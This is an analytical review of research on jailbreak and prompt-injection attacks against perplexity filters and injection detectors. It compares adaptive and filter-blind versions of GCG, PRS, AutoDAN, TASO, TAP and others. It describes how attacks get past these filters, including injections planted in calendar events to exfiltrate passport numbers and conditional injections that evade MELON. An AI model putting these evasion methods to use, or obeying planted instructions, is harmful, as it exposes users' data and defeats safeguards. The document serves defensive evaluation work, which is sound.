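Boreiko and colleagues tested their adapted attacks on 300 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. They attacked ten open models, gave each a safe system prompt (an opening instruction to avoid harmful answers), and used the same judge to decide whether a reply complied. They measured each attack without the filter and its adapted version under the filter. They also passed the results of the unadapted attacks through the filter. For GCG and PRS, these measurements are enough to compare adaptation with strength.

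All the figures come from one set-up, which matters because success rates from different set-ups can differ widely. Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B, but the rate here was 36%, with different requests, a different system prompt and a different judge. Using the older figure as the unfiltered rate would reduce GCG's recovered share from 67% to 43%, even though neither the attack nor the filter had changed.

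### The comparison on Llama-2-7B

| Attack | No filter | Filter-blind, under the filter | Filter-aware, under the filter | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 0% | 24% | 67% |
| PRS | 82% | 0% | 63% | 77% |

PRS is by far the stronger attack when there is no filter, but under the filter it has no advantage over GCG unless it is adapted. Adapting GCG gains 24 points and adapting PRS gains 63, so 39 of those 63 points appear only when the attack is both stronger and adapted. As in the invented table earlier, the credit given to adaptation depends on the order of counting. Adaptation accounts for 24 points if we count it before the switch from GCG to PRS, and for all 63 if we count it after.

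PRS succeeds 2.3 times as often as GCG without the filter and 2.6 times as often when both attacks are adapted. If adapted PRS had kept the same fraction of its unfiltered success as adapted GCG, it would have scored 55%, not far from the actual 63%. An attack's success against the filter can reasonably be described as its unfiltered success, which depends on its strength, multiplied by the fraction that survives the filter, which depends on adaptation. Two attacks are too few to establish this as a rule, but it fits these figures better than adding separate gains.

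The difference between recovered shares of 67% and 77% is probably too small to interpret. GCG's share comes from 72 successes with the filter and 108 without it, and if the two runs were independent, chance could easily move it by 15 points in either direction. The rates that round to 0.00 are much more certain, because each means at most one success in 300 requests. An attacker who repeatedly ran the filter-blind version and submitted whatever passed would therefore probably need hundreds of runs per success, if the method worked at all.

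For Llama-2-7B, then, a test with unadapted attacks would have made the filter look perfect, whether it used GCG or PRS, so choosing a stronger attack from the literature would not have exposed the problem.

### The averages over ten models

Averaged over the ten models, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests without the filter and 24% when adapted to it. PRS succeeded on 89% and 82%. The filter therefore reduced the adapted attacks' success rates by only four points for GCG and seven for PRS, compared with 12 and 19 on Llama-2-7B. Without Llama-2-7B, the average drops were about three points for GCG and six for PRS.

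The published table wrongly gives unadapted GCG an average of 0.09 under the filter, which is the sum of the ten rows. Their mean is 0.009, or about 1%. Correcting the error raises GCG's recovered share from 79% to 85%. The printed average makes the filter look less effective, and adaptation less important, than they were.

Both adapted attacks here do worse than the unfiltered originals, so the share of lost success each one recovers can't exceed the ratio of its success rate to the original's. For PRS that limit is 92%, whatever the filter-blind version's success rate. The limit is informative only if the filter removed most of the original attack's success, which it clearly did on Llama-2-7B.

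A small gap between filter-blind and filter-aware success rates is especially hard to interpret for the three attacks that write more fluent text: PAIR, BEAST and the genetic AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues. (The bigram experiments did not include the left-to-right AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues, so there is no bigram result to compare with its 88% on Vicuna.) If most of an attack's prompts pass the filter anyway, both rates will be close to the unfiltered rate, and the small gap between them shows only that the filter had blocked few prompts, leaving adaptation little success to recover. In an extreme case from *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds.

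However, attacks like PAIR were not the most dangerous, despite their fluency. An attack can pass the filter easily and still be poor at breaking the model behind it.

### What the stronger attack includes

The comparison treats PRS as a stronger version of GCG, but the two differ in at least three ways.

PRS differed from GCG in its budget, as well as in using a template and searching without gradients. GCG ran for its usual 500 steps, or 256,000 trial prompts, and PRS ran for up to 100,000 steps. If each PRS step tests one altered prompt, as in the original attack, PRS tested fewer prompts than GCG despite taking up to 200 times as many steps. But its prompts are longer, so each test takes more computing. Either attack could have had the larger budget, depending on whether one counts steps, prompts or arithmetic operations.

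The 39-point gap between adapted PRS and adapted GCG therefore reflects this whole package, not random search alone. Some of the gap may have little to do with searching, because the template is itself a jailbreak.

The template also makes the zero success rate of filter-blind PRS harder to interpret. That attack fails because the filter blocks its suffix. An attacker could delete the suffix and use only a version of the template that passes the filter, which may well break some of the weaker models. The success rate of that template alone is therefore the fair baseline for the adapted search. This is a reason to trust the Llama-2-7B result more than the 82% average, because in its designers' own tests PRS needed a search and a good initial suffix to succeed reliably on Llama-2-7B.

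Two additional runs would mostly separate the effect of the template from that of the search method. One would put GCG's restricted search inside the PRS template, and the other would send the template through the filter with no optimised suffix. If the first run came close to 63%, the template would explain most of PRS's advantage, but if it stayed near 24%, the search method would matter more.

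None of this affects the comparison between filter-blind and filter-aware PRS in the same way, since both versions use a template and random search. But the filter-aware version had also gone through several rounds of improvement, so the rise from 0% to 63% includes whatever those improvements would have added without a filter. That contribution can't be very large, because filter-aware PRS still did 19 points worse than the original did without a filter, and making the attack stronger would not have got the old suffixes past the filter.

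### Perplexity just under the threshold

Boreiko and colleagues also report that adaptation lowered the median bigram perplexity of attack prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, which is below the filter's threshold of 38,276.

Every adapted prompt has to pass the filter, so half of them must score between the median and the threshold, in the top 6% of the permitted range. The median total improbability score for a window of seven token pairs fell from 49.6 to 31.9, and the limit is 32.1. The median therefore fell by 17.7 points when 17.5 were required, as we would expect if unlikely tokens help the attack and the search uses as many of them as it can.

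Two attacks that include a term for general fluency in their search stay further below the perplexity limit than the restricted search does. The suffixes that Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN wrote for Vicuna had about a seventieth of the perplexity that their filter allowed. The prompts from *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* had an average self-perplexity between 44 and 105 on the four models it attacked, about a fifth of the threshold in each case.

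The adapted prompts also still have very high perplexity under a neural language model, with a median of 56,338 under Llama-2-7B. Assigning equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in that model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so Llama-2-7B predicted the median prompt worse than uniform guessing would.

The attack had therefore adapted to one particular filter without becoming fluent. Most of these prompts would probably fail the filter Boreiko and colleagues used in a further test, which relied on Llama-2-7B's own probabilities with a threshold of 5,000. But the attacker can adapt again, so switching to that filter would not necessarily stop the attacks.

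Evaluations could usefully report how far below the threshold successful prompts score. If the scores cluster just under it, the search probably used the threshold, or someone selected prompts by it. Selection alone is an unlikely explanation here because almost none of the unadapted prompts passed. Moving the threshold and repeating the attack is a cleaner check. If the attack depends on the threshold, the scores should move with it, whereas the scores of AutoDAN's suffixes would stay the same. A large margin doesn't rule out adaptation, because an attacker may have known exactly what the filter measures and used a heavier penalty than necessary.

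### The self-perplexity test and the result from 2023

The bigram filter differs so much from the 2023 filters that the result could have been specific to counting token pairs. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also adapted PRS to a windowed filter that uses probabilities from Llama-2-7B, the model under attack. They ran this comparison on 50 requests and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single additions or multiplications.

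| Filter | ASR of adapted PRS | Computing (FLOPs) | Relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| Self-perplexity | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

(The attack in the first row had no filter to adapt to.)

The two filters reduced the attack's success by the same 28 points. A rate of 62% is 31 successes in 50 requests, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so one filter could be noticeably harder to evade than the other without this test showing it. The test does show that a search can find many prompts that pass a self-perplexity filter and break a safety-trained model.

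The extra computing for self-perplexity probably comes mostly from rejected proposals, each of which wastes a model run instead of a table lookup.

The compute figures aren't directly comparable, because the self-perplexity search stopped after 10,000 steps, a tenth of the limit in the main experiment. With more steps, it would have used more compute and might have succeeded on more requests. The 62% is therefore the result at a limit of 10,000 steps, and the factor of 6.8 is a rough indication of relative compute.

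In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that GCG with a perplexity penalty could not produce prompts that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. That left open whether few such prompts existed or GCG was bad at finding them. The later test makes the second explanation much more likely, at least for filters with a generous threshold. It also used Llama-2-7B, a harder target than the Vicuna and Guanaco models used to optimise the earlier suffixes.

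The attack's success doesn't show that it would have beaten the exact 2023 filter, which had a much stricter threshold. A hard restriction also replaced the penalty, random search replaced GCG, and the request gained a template, so the success can't be attributed to the restriction alone. A natural test would be to keep the 2023 filter and compare penalised GCG with restricted GCG, then add the template. If restricted GCG succeeded where penalised GCG had failed, the penalty would have been the main obstacle.

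Jain and colleagues limited their claim to the optimisers of the time, and in that narrow sense it still holds, because PRS did not appear until 2024. But random search is far older than GCG, and people were already writing jailbreak templates by hand in 2023, so the parts of a successful attack were available before anyone combined them. Readers can easily mistake a claim about the optimisers available at the time for one about what attackers could have built.

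### A tighter threshold

The adapted attacks did much worse when Boreiko and colleagues lowered the bigram threshold until only 95% of ordinary text passed. None then succeeded on more than about 25% of requests.

That is a substantial reduction, but the filter now blocks 1 in 20 ordinary texts instead of 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 prompts were an attack and the filter caught every attack, it would block about five innocent prompts per attack, compared with one for every ten attacks at the original threshold.

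It is also hard to tell how much of the reduction would last. A tighter threshold rules out some effective prompts for every attacker. It also makes a restricted search more likely to get stuck, but that effect might shrink with more steps, a better starting suffix, or moves that replace a whole phrase at once. These particular searches achieved 25% at that threshold, and a better search might exceed that. The falling success rates of 2023 had the same ambiguity at a lower level of attack.

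*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* gives some reason to doubt that a strict threshold is enough. It set its self-perplexity filters to reject a tenth of ordinary prompts, measured on the opening messages of 5,000 English chatbot conversations. Its attack still succeeded on about 85% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Those filters scored the whole prompt, which makes them easier to evade than windowed filters with the same benign pass rate, so the result doesn't predict how well the bigram filter would work at a 95% pass rate.

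The same experiment illustrates why Boreiko and colleagues preferred one set of counts for every model. Blocking a tenth of ordinary prompts required a threshold of 245 for Mistral-7B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a score of 400 would fail the filter for Mistral-7B but pass the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Whether extra computing counts as security

If an attacker can still get past a filter but needs seven times as much compute, it is debatable whether the filter has made the system more secure.

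Jain and colleagues would in principle count the extra computation an attack needs in the filter's favour, if the increase were dramatic. Boreiko and colleagues report the computation each attack used alongside its success rate and perplexity, so a reader can see when one attack beats another only by using more. This doesn't commit them to the view that an attack is harmless if it needs a lot of computation.

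*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because it aims to test whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. It accepts that some real systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can perform, but argues that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not provide "true complexity-theoretic security". None of the twelve defences it tested was a perplexity filter, so its argument offers a standard for judging the bigram filter, but no evidence about it.

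The disagreement is less sharp once the figures are converted into time. If one high-end graphics processor sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is plausible, and the figures are averages per request, the attack takes about six minutes without a filter, nine with the bigram filter and 39 with the self-perplexity filter. Allowing for failures, the computation per success rises about twofold with the bigram filter and tenfold with the self-perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues describe a gap of five to six orders of magnitude between attacks on text and attacks on images, so a tenfold increase is hard to call dramatic by their own standard, and it is far from cryptographic protection.

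The bigram filter might still matter to an operator who faces many casual attackers. Someone who gives up after a few minutes, or who only knows how to run the published version of GCG, will fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* likewise calls detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the benefit is smaller if one person does the demanding search and shares the resulting prompts.

How much harder a filter makes an attack also depends on the best search anyone has tried so far. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrote existing attack algorithms and raised the best success rate against one safety model from 48% to 80% on the same computing budget, in tests that didn't involve a perplexity filter. Better search can also reduce the measured difficulty a filter adds, without any change to the filter, so the factor of 6.8 and the drop from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B should each be reported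 with the name and date of the attack used.

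## Attacks that pass the filter without being aimed at it

The adapted attacks on the bigram filter checked every change to the prompt against the filter. Several other papers report getting past a perplexity filter with attacks that did little or no such checking, usually in a short test near the end of a paper about something else. Most of these attacks' prompts pass, while GCG's success rate falls to almost zero, so these results at first look worse for perplexity filters than the bigram experiments do.

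The attacks optimise different things. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) improves a jailbreak template and a GCG suffix in turn. After each failure, a second language model describes how the target avoided the request, and the program adds a rule against that behaviour to the template. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples replies from the target model, picks a harmful and relevant one, and optimises the suffix towards that reply's first 20 tokens instead of GCG's fixed target opening. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) looks for suffixes that close the gap between a model's scores for first words that refuse and first words that agree. It searches on the smallest model of a family and reuses the suffixes on the larger ones.

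| Attack | Target | Scoring model | Filter | Attack's ASR, without → with filter | GCG's ASR, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASO | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Whole prompt, threshold 400 | 88% → 88% | 44% → 0% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | Llama-3-8B | Not named | Three-token windows, threshold at the 99th percentile of clean text | 100% → 87% | 42% → 0% |
| Logit-gap steering | Average of 13 models | Llama-3.2-1B | Whole prompt, threshold 1,000 | 76.9% → 76.0% | 64.7% → 1.0% |

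The rows aren't comparable with each other. In the last row, for instance, each attack has eight suffixes and succeeds if any of them works.

### How the prompts got through

TASO's prompts each end in a 50-token suffix that the program optimises with no regard for fluency, but they probably pass the filter because the template lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt. If the suffix averages a negative log-probability of 10 per token and the rest of the prompt averages 3 (a perplexity of about 20), 67 tokens of ordinary text are enough to bring the whole prompt's perplexity under 400. TASO's starting template is longer than that before the program adds any rules. The ASR is the same with and without the filter, so the filter apparently blocked none of the 44 successful prompts.

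The Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack faced a filter that scored three tokens at a time, which leaves almost no room for dilution. Its suffixes averaged only 3.16 tokens on Llama-3-8B, and Xiu and colleagues describe them as short, fluent phrases. The loss contains a term for this:

$$100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} - 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}$$

The last term makes refusal words less likely. The formula comes from COLD-Attack, a 2024 method that optimises a suffix as continuous scores, then converts them to tokens. COLD-Attack was the only comparison attack to get anything past the filter, at 26%, down from 35% without it. GCG and two attacks that build on it, I-GCG and AdvPrefix, fell to 0%.

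Being short helps in itself, because a 20-token suffix contains 18 three-token windows and a three-token suffix contains one. If each window passed 95% of the time, independently of the others, the long suffix would pass 40% of the time and the short one 95%. (Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real difference is smaller.)

Li and Liu attribute their result to the fluency of their suffixes, which had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's. But their own control undermines this explanation. They also tested unoptimised strings of random characters followed by a short affirmative opener, and the filter reduced the ASR of those only from 54.4% to 52.7%. The random strings were far from fluent, with a perplexity of about 871, but a threshold of 1,000 on the whole prompt let most of them through. The optimised suffixes were therefore much more fluent than this filter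 required.

### How far the filter entered the search

TASO's search did not use the perplexity filter, so it reached its 88% without adapting to the filter. Li and Liu's attack is a mixed case, because they designed one of its search variants partly in response to how easily perplexity filters flag unnatural text. That variant builds suffixes from phrases the model would be likely to generate. Like the AutoDAN attack of Zhu and colleagues, it aims for fluency in general and uses no perplexity threshold.

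The Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack is harder to classify. Xiu and colleagues placed the filter in front of the target model both during the attack and in the final test. Whenever the filter blocked a prompt, the program received a fixed refusal instead of the model's reply. The program also stopped as soon as a prompt succeeded, so the filter's decisions helped determine when the search ended. This feedback makes the 87% result partly filter-aware.

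The feedback may not have helped much. In the published algorithm, the program changes the suffix only after finding a harmful reply to aim for. If the filter blocks the current suffix, every sampled reply is a refusal, and the program could keep sampling with that suffix until its budget runs out. This may account for some of the 13 lost points. Xiu and colleagues call their attack "adaptive to different defenses", but they describe no change to the loss or the search for this defence. To find out what the feedback contributed, they would have to run the attack without the filter and then pass the resulting prompts through it.

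### The detector that never fired

The August 2026 audit *Breaking the Assumptions* tested 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The audit used no optimiser, and the prompts rely on their meaning, for example by setting up a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The auditors assumed an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

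The figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence. It includes each prompt thirty times, once for every combination of six target models and five thresholds. If one reference model scored all the prompts, as the description suggests, changing the target could not change a prompt's perplexity. The test is then closer to 100 independent trials than to 3,000, and the true detection rate for prompts of this kind could be as high as about 3%, which is still very poor.

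A separate token-ratio rule "filtered" another 803 records, or 26.76%, none of which had a perplexity above the threshold. The auditors don't define the rule, and "filtered" could mean that it blocked these records or let them through. Blocking seems the more natural reading. If so, the defence as a whole stopped more than a quarter of the records, and the zero applies only to its perplexity component. On either reading, the 803 are not perplexity detections. Confusingly, the audit's configuration also calls the perplexity filter itself a token-ratio detector, with thresholds between 2 and 10, which are far too low to be ordinary perplexity thresholds.

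The average ASR was 13.3% with no defence and 11.5% with this one. The drop must have come from the token-ratio rule or from random variation in the models' replies, because the detector never fired. There was some random variation, because Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5%, and a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more compliant.

### GCG as the comparison attack

GCG's score in these tests confirms little more than that the filter was working. Alon and Kamfonas developed their detector using GCG's output. Wang and colleagues took their threshold of 400 from that work, and Li and Liu took their threshold of 1,000 from it. An unmodified GCG therefore has to get past a filter that its own suffixes helped to calibrate, and almost any other attack will look good by comparison. The size of GCG's drop also depends on the set-up. Its ASR under Li and Liu's filter was 1.0% when they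 scored the prompts with Llama-3.2-1B, but 13.9% when they used GPT-2.

A fair comparison would test the new attack against a filter-aware version of GCG or random search, given the same budget and any template the new attack uses. In the bigram experiments on Llama-2-7B, the model in TASO's filter test, adaptation raised GCG's success rate from 0% to 24% and PRS's from 0% to 63%. These figures can't simply stand in for the missing comparison, because the filter and the sample of requests were different, but they are a good reason not to treat GCG's 0% as the best an older attack could do.

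Wang and colleagues did run a more useful comparison attack, but they didn't report its result under the filter. To test the parts of their method, they kept the starting template fixed and optimised only the suffix, restarting the search when it failed. This attack succeeded on 70% of requests to Llama-2-7B. Its prompts combine a readable template with an optimised suffix, like TASO's, so most of them would probably have scored below 400 as well. If they all did, TASO's lead under the filter would be 18 points instead of 88, and all of it would come from attack strength.

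COLD-Attack is the most informative comparison for the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack because the two share a loss function. COLD-Attack kept about 74% of its successes under the filter. If the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack had kept the same fraction, it would have scored 74% under the filter. By this estimate, about 48 of the 61 points between the two attacks under the filter come from the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack's greater strength, and the other 13 come from its greater ability to pass the filter.

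Matching the attacks' budgets is hard. Xiu and colleagues gave every attack 300 iterations, down from the usual 2,000 for COLD-Attack. That count leaves out the work their own attack did in each round to sample at least 30 replies and have GPT-4o score them. GPT-4o then judged the final results by the same criteria, which the new attack had used to select its targets and the older attacks had not. Li and Liu's comparison is unequal in the other direction, since finding eight GCG suffixes took about 17 times as much computation as finding eight of their own.

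### When it matters why a prompt passed

A defender could reasonably argue that it doesn't matter whether an attack was aimed at the filter. Someone who runs Llama-2-7B behind a threshold of 400 needs to know that TASO breaks it on 88% of requests. An attacker who knows about the filter can also run TASO, so an informed attacker could do at least as well. *Breaking the Assumptions* defends its choice of attacker similarly, arguing that a defence's failure against off-the-shelf attacks can't be excused by its robustness to adaptive ones.

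A high ASR from an attack that wasn't aimed at the filter seems to be a good reason not to rely on the filter, but a low ASR from such an attack is very weak evidence that the filter is reliable.

But these results show only that the filter misses a certain kind of prompt. They provide almost no information about how well it resists an attacker who starts with a blocked prompt and tries to change it until it passes. TASO's success rate is the same with and without the filter, so the recovered share is undefined.

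An operator needs that information when considering a new threshold. Suppose 40 of TASO's 44 successful prompts score below 200 (an invented figure). Lowering the threshold from 400 to 200 would then reduce the ASR from 88% to 80%. The operator could work this out by rescoring the saved prompts, because a filter-blind attack produces the same prompts whatever the threshold is. With a filter-aware attack, the same calculation can be badly wrong. Half of the adapted prompts in the bigram experiments scored within 6% of the threshold, so lowering it by 6% would block about half of the saved prompts. But an attacker could rerun the search with the new limit and replace many of them, and the operator could only find out how many by repeating the attack.

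The right repair also depends on why a prompt passed. If TASO gets through because its template dilutes the suffix, scoring the prompt in windows might catch it. The random strings in Li and Liu's test point to a threshold that is too lenient for whole prompts. Li and Liu suggest scoring the suffix alone, though they didn't test this. Neither change would do much against the audit's role-play prompts, which contain no unlikely stretch of text. Stopping those prompts requires a defence that responds to meaning.

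Li and Liu tested one such defence by applying Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or harmful, to the target's replies. On its own, it reduced the ASR of their attack from 76.9% to 17.5%, that of GCG from 64.7% to 8.5% and that of the random strings from 54.4% to 6.1%. It blocked a similar share of replies for all three because it classifies the reply, regardless of how strange the suffix was. For the classifier and the perplexity filter together, they give an ASR of 16.6–17.5% for their own attack, at most 1.0% for GCG and at most 6.1% for the random strings. These ranges are exactly what the two separate tests imply, so they may have been calculated rather than measured. Either way, adding the perplexity filter lowers the ASR of their attack, the most successful of the three, by at most 0.9 percentage points.

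The 17.5% has the same limitation as the perplexity results, because Li and Liu did not account for Llama Guard in their search. Wang and colleagues did adapt TASO to classifiers of this family, although theirs checked the prompt and not the reply. They added the classifier's probability of answering "safe" to the loss, with the same weight as the target opening, and the attack succeeded on 84% to 86% of requests to Llama-2-7B, depending on the classifier version. They could have added a perplexity term in the same way, but it would not have helped TASO at a threshold of 400.

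## Prompt-injection defences: changing the attack and knowing the defence

In the attacks discussed so far, the person sending the prompt wants an answer that the model should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The target is the user's agent, a language model that can call tools such as an email program or a calendar. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the latest email, and the email might tell the agent to forward the user's files. Refusal training does little against this, because the request is an attack only by virtue of who made it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow such an instruction, since forwarding a file is a legitimate request.

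An operator can run a perplexity filter on tool outputs before the agent reads them. A plainly worded injection is ordinary prose, so the filter will rarely catch it. The filter matters mainly when the attacker adds an optimised string to make the agent more likely to obey.

### Two kinds of string under one filter

Zhan and colleagues ran this test in March 2025 on 100 cases drawn at random from InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injections. Half try to make the agent do direct harm, such as making a payment, and half try to steal data, which requires the agent to fetch the data with one tool and send it with another. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's tools, which is a more reliable criterion than searching a reply for refusal phrases.

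One agent was Vicuna-7B with a prompt explaining how to use tools, and the other was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained to call them. Each agent's own model computed the perplexity of the tool's response. Zhan and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any response that contained a plain injection, so every plain injection passed. Jain and colleagues had set their threshold in much the same way, using plain AdvBench requests. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much harmless tool output the filter would block.

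They then compared two ways of making the added string: GCG, run as if there were no defence, and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which generates readable text from left to right.

| String added to the injection | ASR, Vicuna-7B agent | ASR, Llama-3-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 9% |
| GCG, made without regard to the filter | 24% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 61% |

The first row comes from runs with no defence, but the filter flagged none of those injections, so it would have changed nothing.

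Zhan and colleagues compare the second row with the third, which gives a rise of 52 points on Vicuna and 39 on Llama 3. A comparison should start from the best of the older options, including adding no string at all. On Vicuna, the best older option is the plain injection, which works in 56% of cases and always passes the filter. AutoDAN gains 20 points over it, so the 52-point figure overstates the benefit of adapting. On Llama 3, the plain injection rarely works, and GCG's string more than doubles its success even with the filter in place, so 39 points is a fair figure.

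### What the new algorithm changed

Switching to AutoDAN changed the search method and several settings. AutoDAN ran for 1,000 steps, while the ordinary GCG runs that Zhan and colleagues list, all against other defences, ran for 500. GCG's strings were 20 tokens long, while AutoDAN's had no fixed length. On Llama 3, the listed GCG runs put the string before the injected instruction, where it worked better, and AutoDAN put it after. The table shows the better of two candidate attacks. Zhan and colleagues had also tried the genetic AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues and found that it struggled with injections, perhaps because an agent's context is so long.

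A rough calculation suggests that most of AutoDAN's lead over GCG came from passing the filter, since the two kinds of string worked about equally well once past it. The filter flagged 65% of the cases with GCG strings and 1% of those with AutoDAN strings. The paper gives only one figure for GCG, with no agent specified. If it holds for both agents, 35 of the 100 GCG cases got through, and 24 of them succeeded on Vicuna and 22 on Llama 3. Among the cases that passed, GCG's success rate was then 69% on Vicuna and 63% on Llama 3, compared with 77% and 62% for AutoDAN.

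The cases that passed the filter weren't a random sample. The filter scores the tool's whole response, so a gibberish string is more likely to pass when it sits in a long stretch of ordinary text. Cases with long responses may also be easier or harder to attack than the rest.

Even if the estimate is right, it can't show whether the attack needed a new algorithm to get past the filter. Testing that requires running the same search algorithm with and without the filter in its objective. Against a detector trained to recognise injections, Zhan and colleagues gave GCG a second objective, to make the detector output "benign". The detection rate fell from 61% for plain injections to 1% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 3. The natural control for the perplexity filter would have been GCG with perplexity as its second objective and the same 20 tokens and 500 steps, but their list of attacks pairs that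 filter only with AutoDAN.

They did test the strings made for each defence against the other defences, and report that the strings made for the perplexity filter clearly beat the others against that filter. But the other strings all came from some form of GCG without a perplexity term. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) repeats the swap with a group of debating agents behind a self-perplexity filter. The filter caught GCG strings fairly easily and was almost useless against strings from an attack called AutoDAN, but this result also leaves unclear whether the difference comes from adaptation to the filter or from a stronger attack.

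### The same search with the filter in the loop

Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0 come closer to providing the missing control, because the researchers ran each attack both with and without the filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests its defences in a scenario where the agent reads a shared calendar event containing planted text meant to make the agent write the user's passport number into that event. Each planted text has to work in many conversations, and the researchers tested it on 500 that the search had not seen. They set the perplexity threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless text.

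Two of the three attacks, TAP and Actor Critic, use a language model to write and revise readable injections. TAP scores each attempt by how closely the agent's output matches the desired tool call, and Actor Critic scores it by the probability the target assigns to that call. The third, Beam Search, appends random tokens to a plainly worded instruction and keeps those that make the tool call more likely.

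| Attack | No filter | Search without the filter, then filtered | Search with the filter in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

Putting the filter in the attack loop helped only Actor Critic, which recovered about 31% of the success that the filter had removed. TAP did about 37 points worse with the filter in the loop, and Beam Search did about 30 points worse. The recovered share is not meaningful for these two attacks because the filter had removed less than one point of their success.

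The researchers suspect something like gradient obfuscation, a problem known from image defences, in which a defence gives the search poor guidance but doesn't stop the attacks that exist. If the only feedback is that the filter blocked an attempt, the search can't distinguish a text that would have fooled the agent from a hopeless one, and it may abandon a promising line. Across all eight defences in the study, attacks did worse with the defence in the loop than without it in 8 of 24 pairings. Whatever the cause, an attacker who knows about the filter can still run the search without the filter in the loop. The relevant figure is therefore 99.8% for TAP, and reporting only TAP's "adaptive" result would have made the filter look much better than it was.

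The middle column also reflects some adaptation to the filter. Each attack produced fewer than 20 finished texts, and the researchers reported whichever did best with the defence switched on. This is the easiest of the adaptations described earlier, running an unmodified attack several times and using what passes. The researchers expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search, which uses random tokens, but it instead hurt Actor Critic, which writes natural language. The small number of texts may explain this, since an attack can lose 30 points if the filter happens to block its best one.

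### A general search against twelve defences

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported attacks on twelve defences, none of them a perplexity filter. Some add warnings or markers to the prompt, some retrain the model, some put a detector around it, and some rely on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

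Most of the tests on agents used an automated search that works with whole sentences. A language model reads some earlier attempts and proposes new wordings. The program plants each one, runs the defended agent and records the result. A second model rates how close the attempt came to succeeding, on a scale from 1 to 10. The best attempts go into a database that supplies the examples for the next round. When a detector guards the agent, the attacker also receives the detector's verdict and confidence score. The search can query the agent up to 800 times per case.

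The table shows results for four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The attacks ran on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, and the fixed injection is a standard text included in the benchmark. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes, measured on the whole benchmark.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed injection | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
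| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

(For Protect AI, the researchers left out some cases that the detector made impossible.)

In the first row, the agent has no detector for the search to adapt to, so the rise in success rate from 30% to 100% shows how much stronger the search is than the fixed injection. That greater strength must also explain most of the rise from 26% to 94% under PromptGuard. PromptGuard let through 87% of the fixed injection's successes, and if it had let through the same share of the search's, the search would have scored 87% without any adaptation.

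PIGuard is different because the fixed injection never succeeded against it. To reach 71%, the search had to produce a kind of text that PIGuard lets through. The feedback may have guided the search to such texts, or a language model that writes varied, businesslike prose may produce them anyway. Running the search on the unguarded agent and then testing the resulting texts on PIGuard would separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. PIGuard also resisted best, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

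With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed injection never worked, even without a defence, so any detector added to that model would get a perfect score on the fixed test. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector and in 49% to 81% with a detector.

### What knowing the defence adds: MELON

One of the twelve defences, MELON, gives a more direct measure of the effect of knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes one of the same tool calls in both runs, the call can't have come from the user's request, so MELON flags the tool's output as containing an injection.

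*The Attacker Moves Second* describes two attacks on MELON with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. In the first, the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence. The search still succeeded in 76% of cases, because by chance it found texts that triggered the malicious call in the real run but not in the summarising run. In the second, the attacker knew the MELON paper and its implementation. The model proposing new texts soon found injections that ask for the malicious action only if the agent isn't summarising, and the attack succeeded in 95% of cases.

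The 19-point gain is unusually easy to interpret because the attacker's knowledge changed while the kind of search and the agent stayed the same. If both attacks ran on the usual 80 cases, they succeeded on about 61 and 76, a difference too large for the choice of cases to explain. However, results vary a lot between runs of the search, and each attack had only one run per case.

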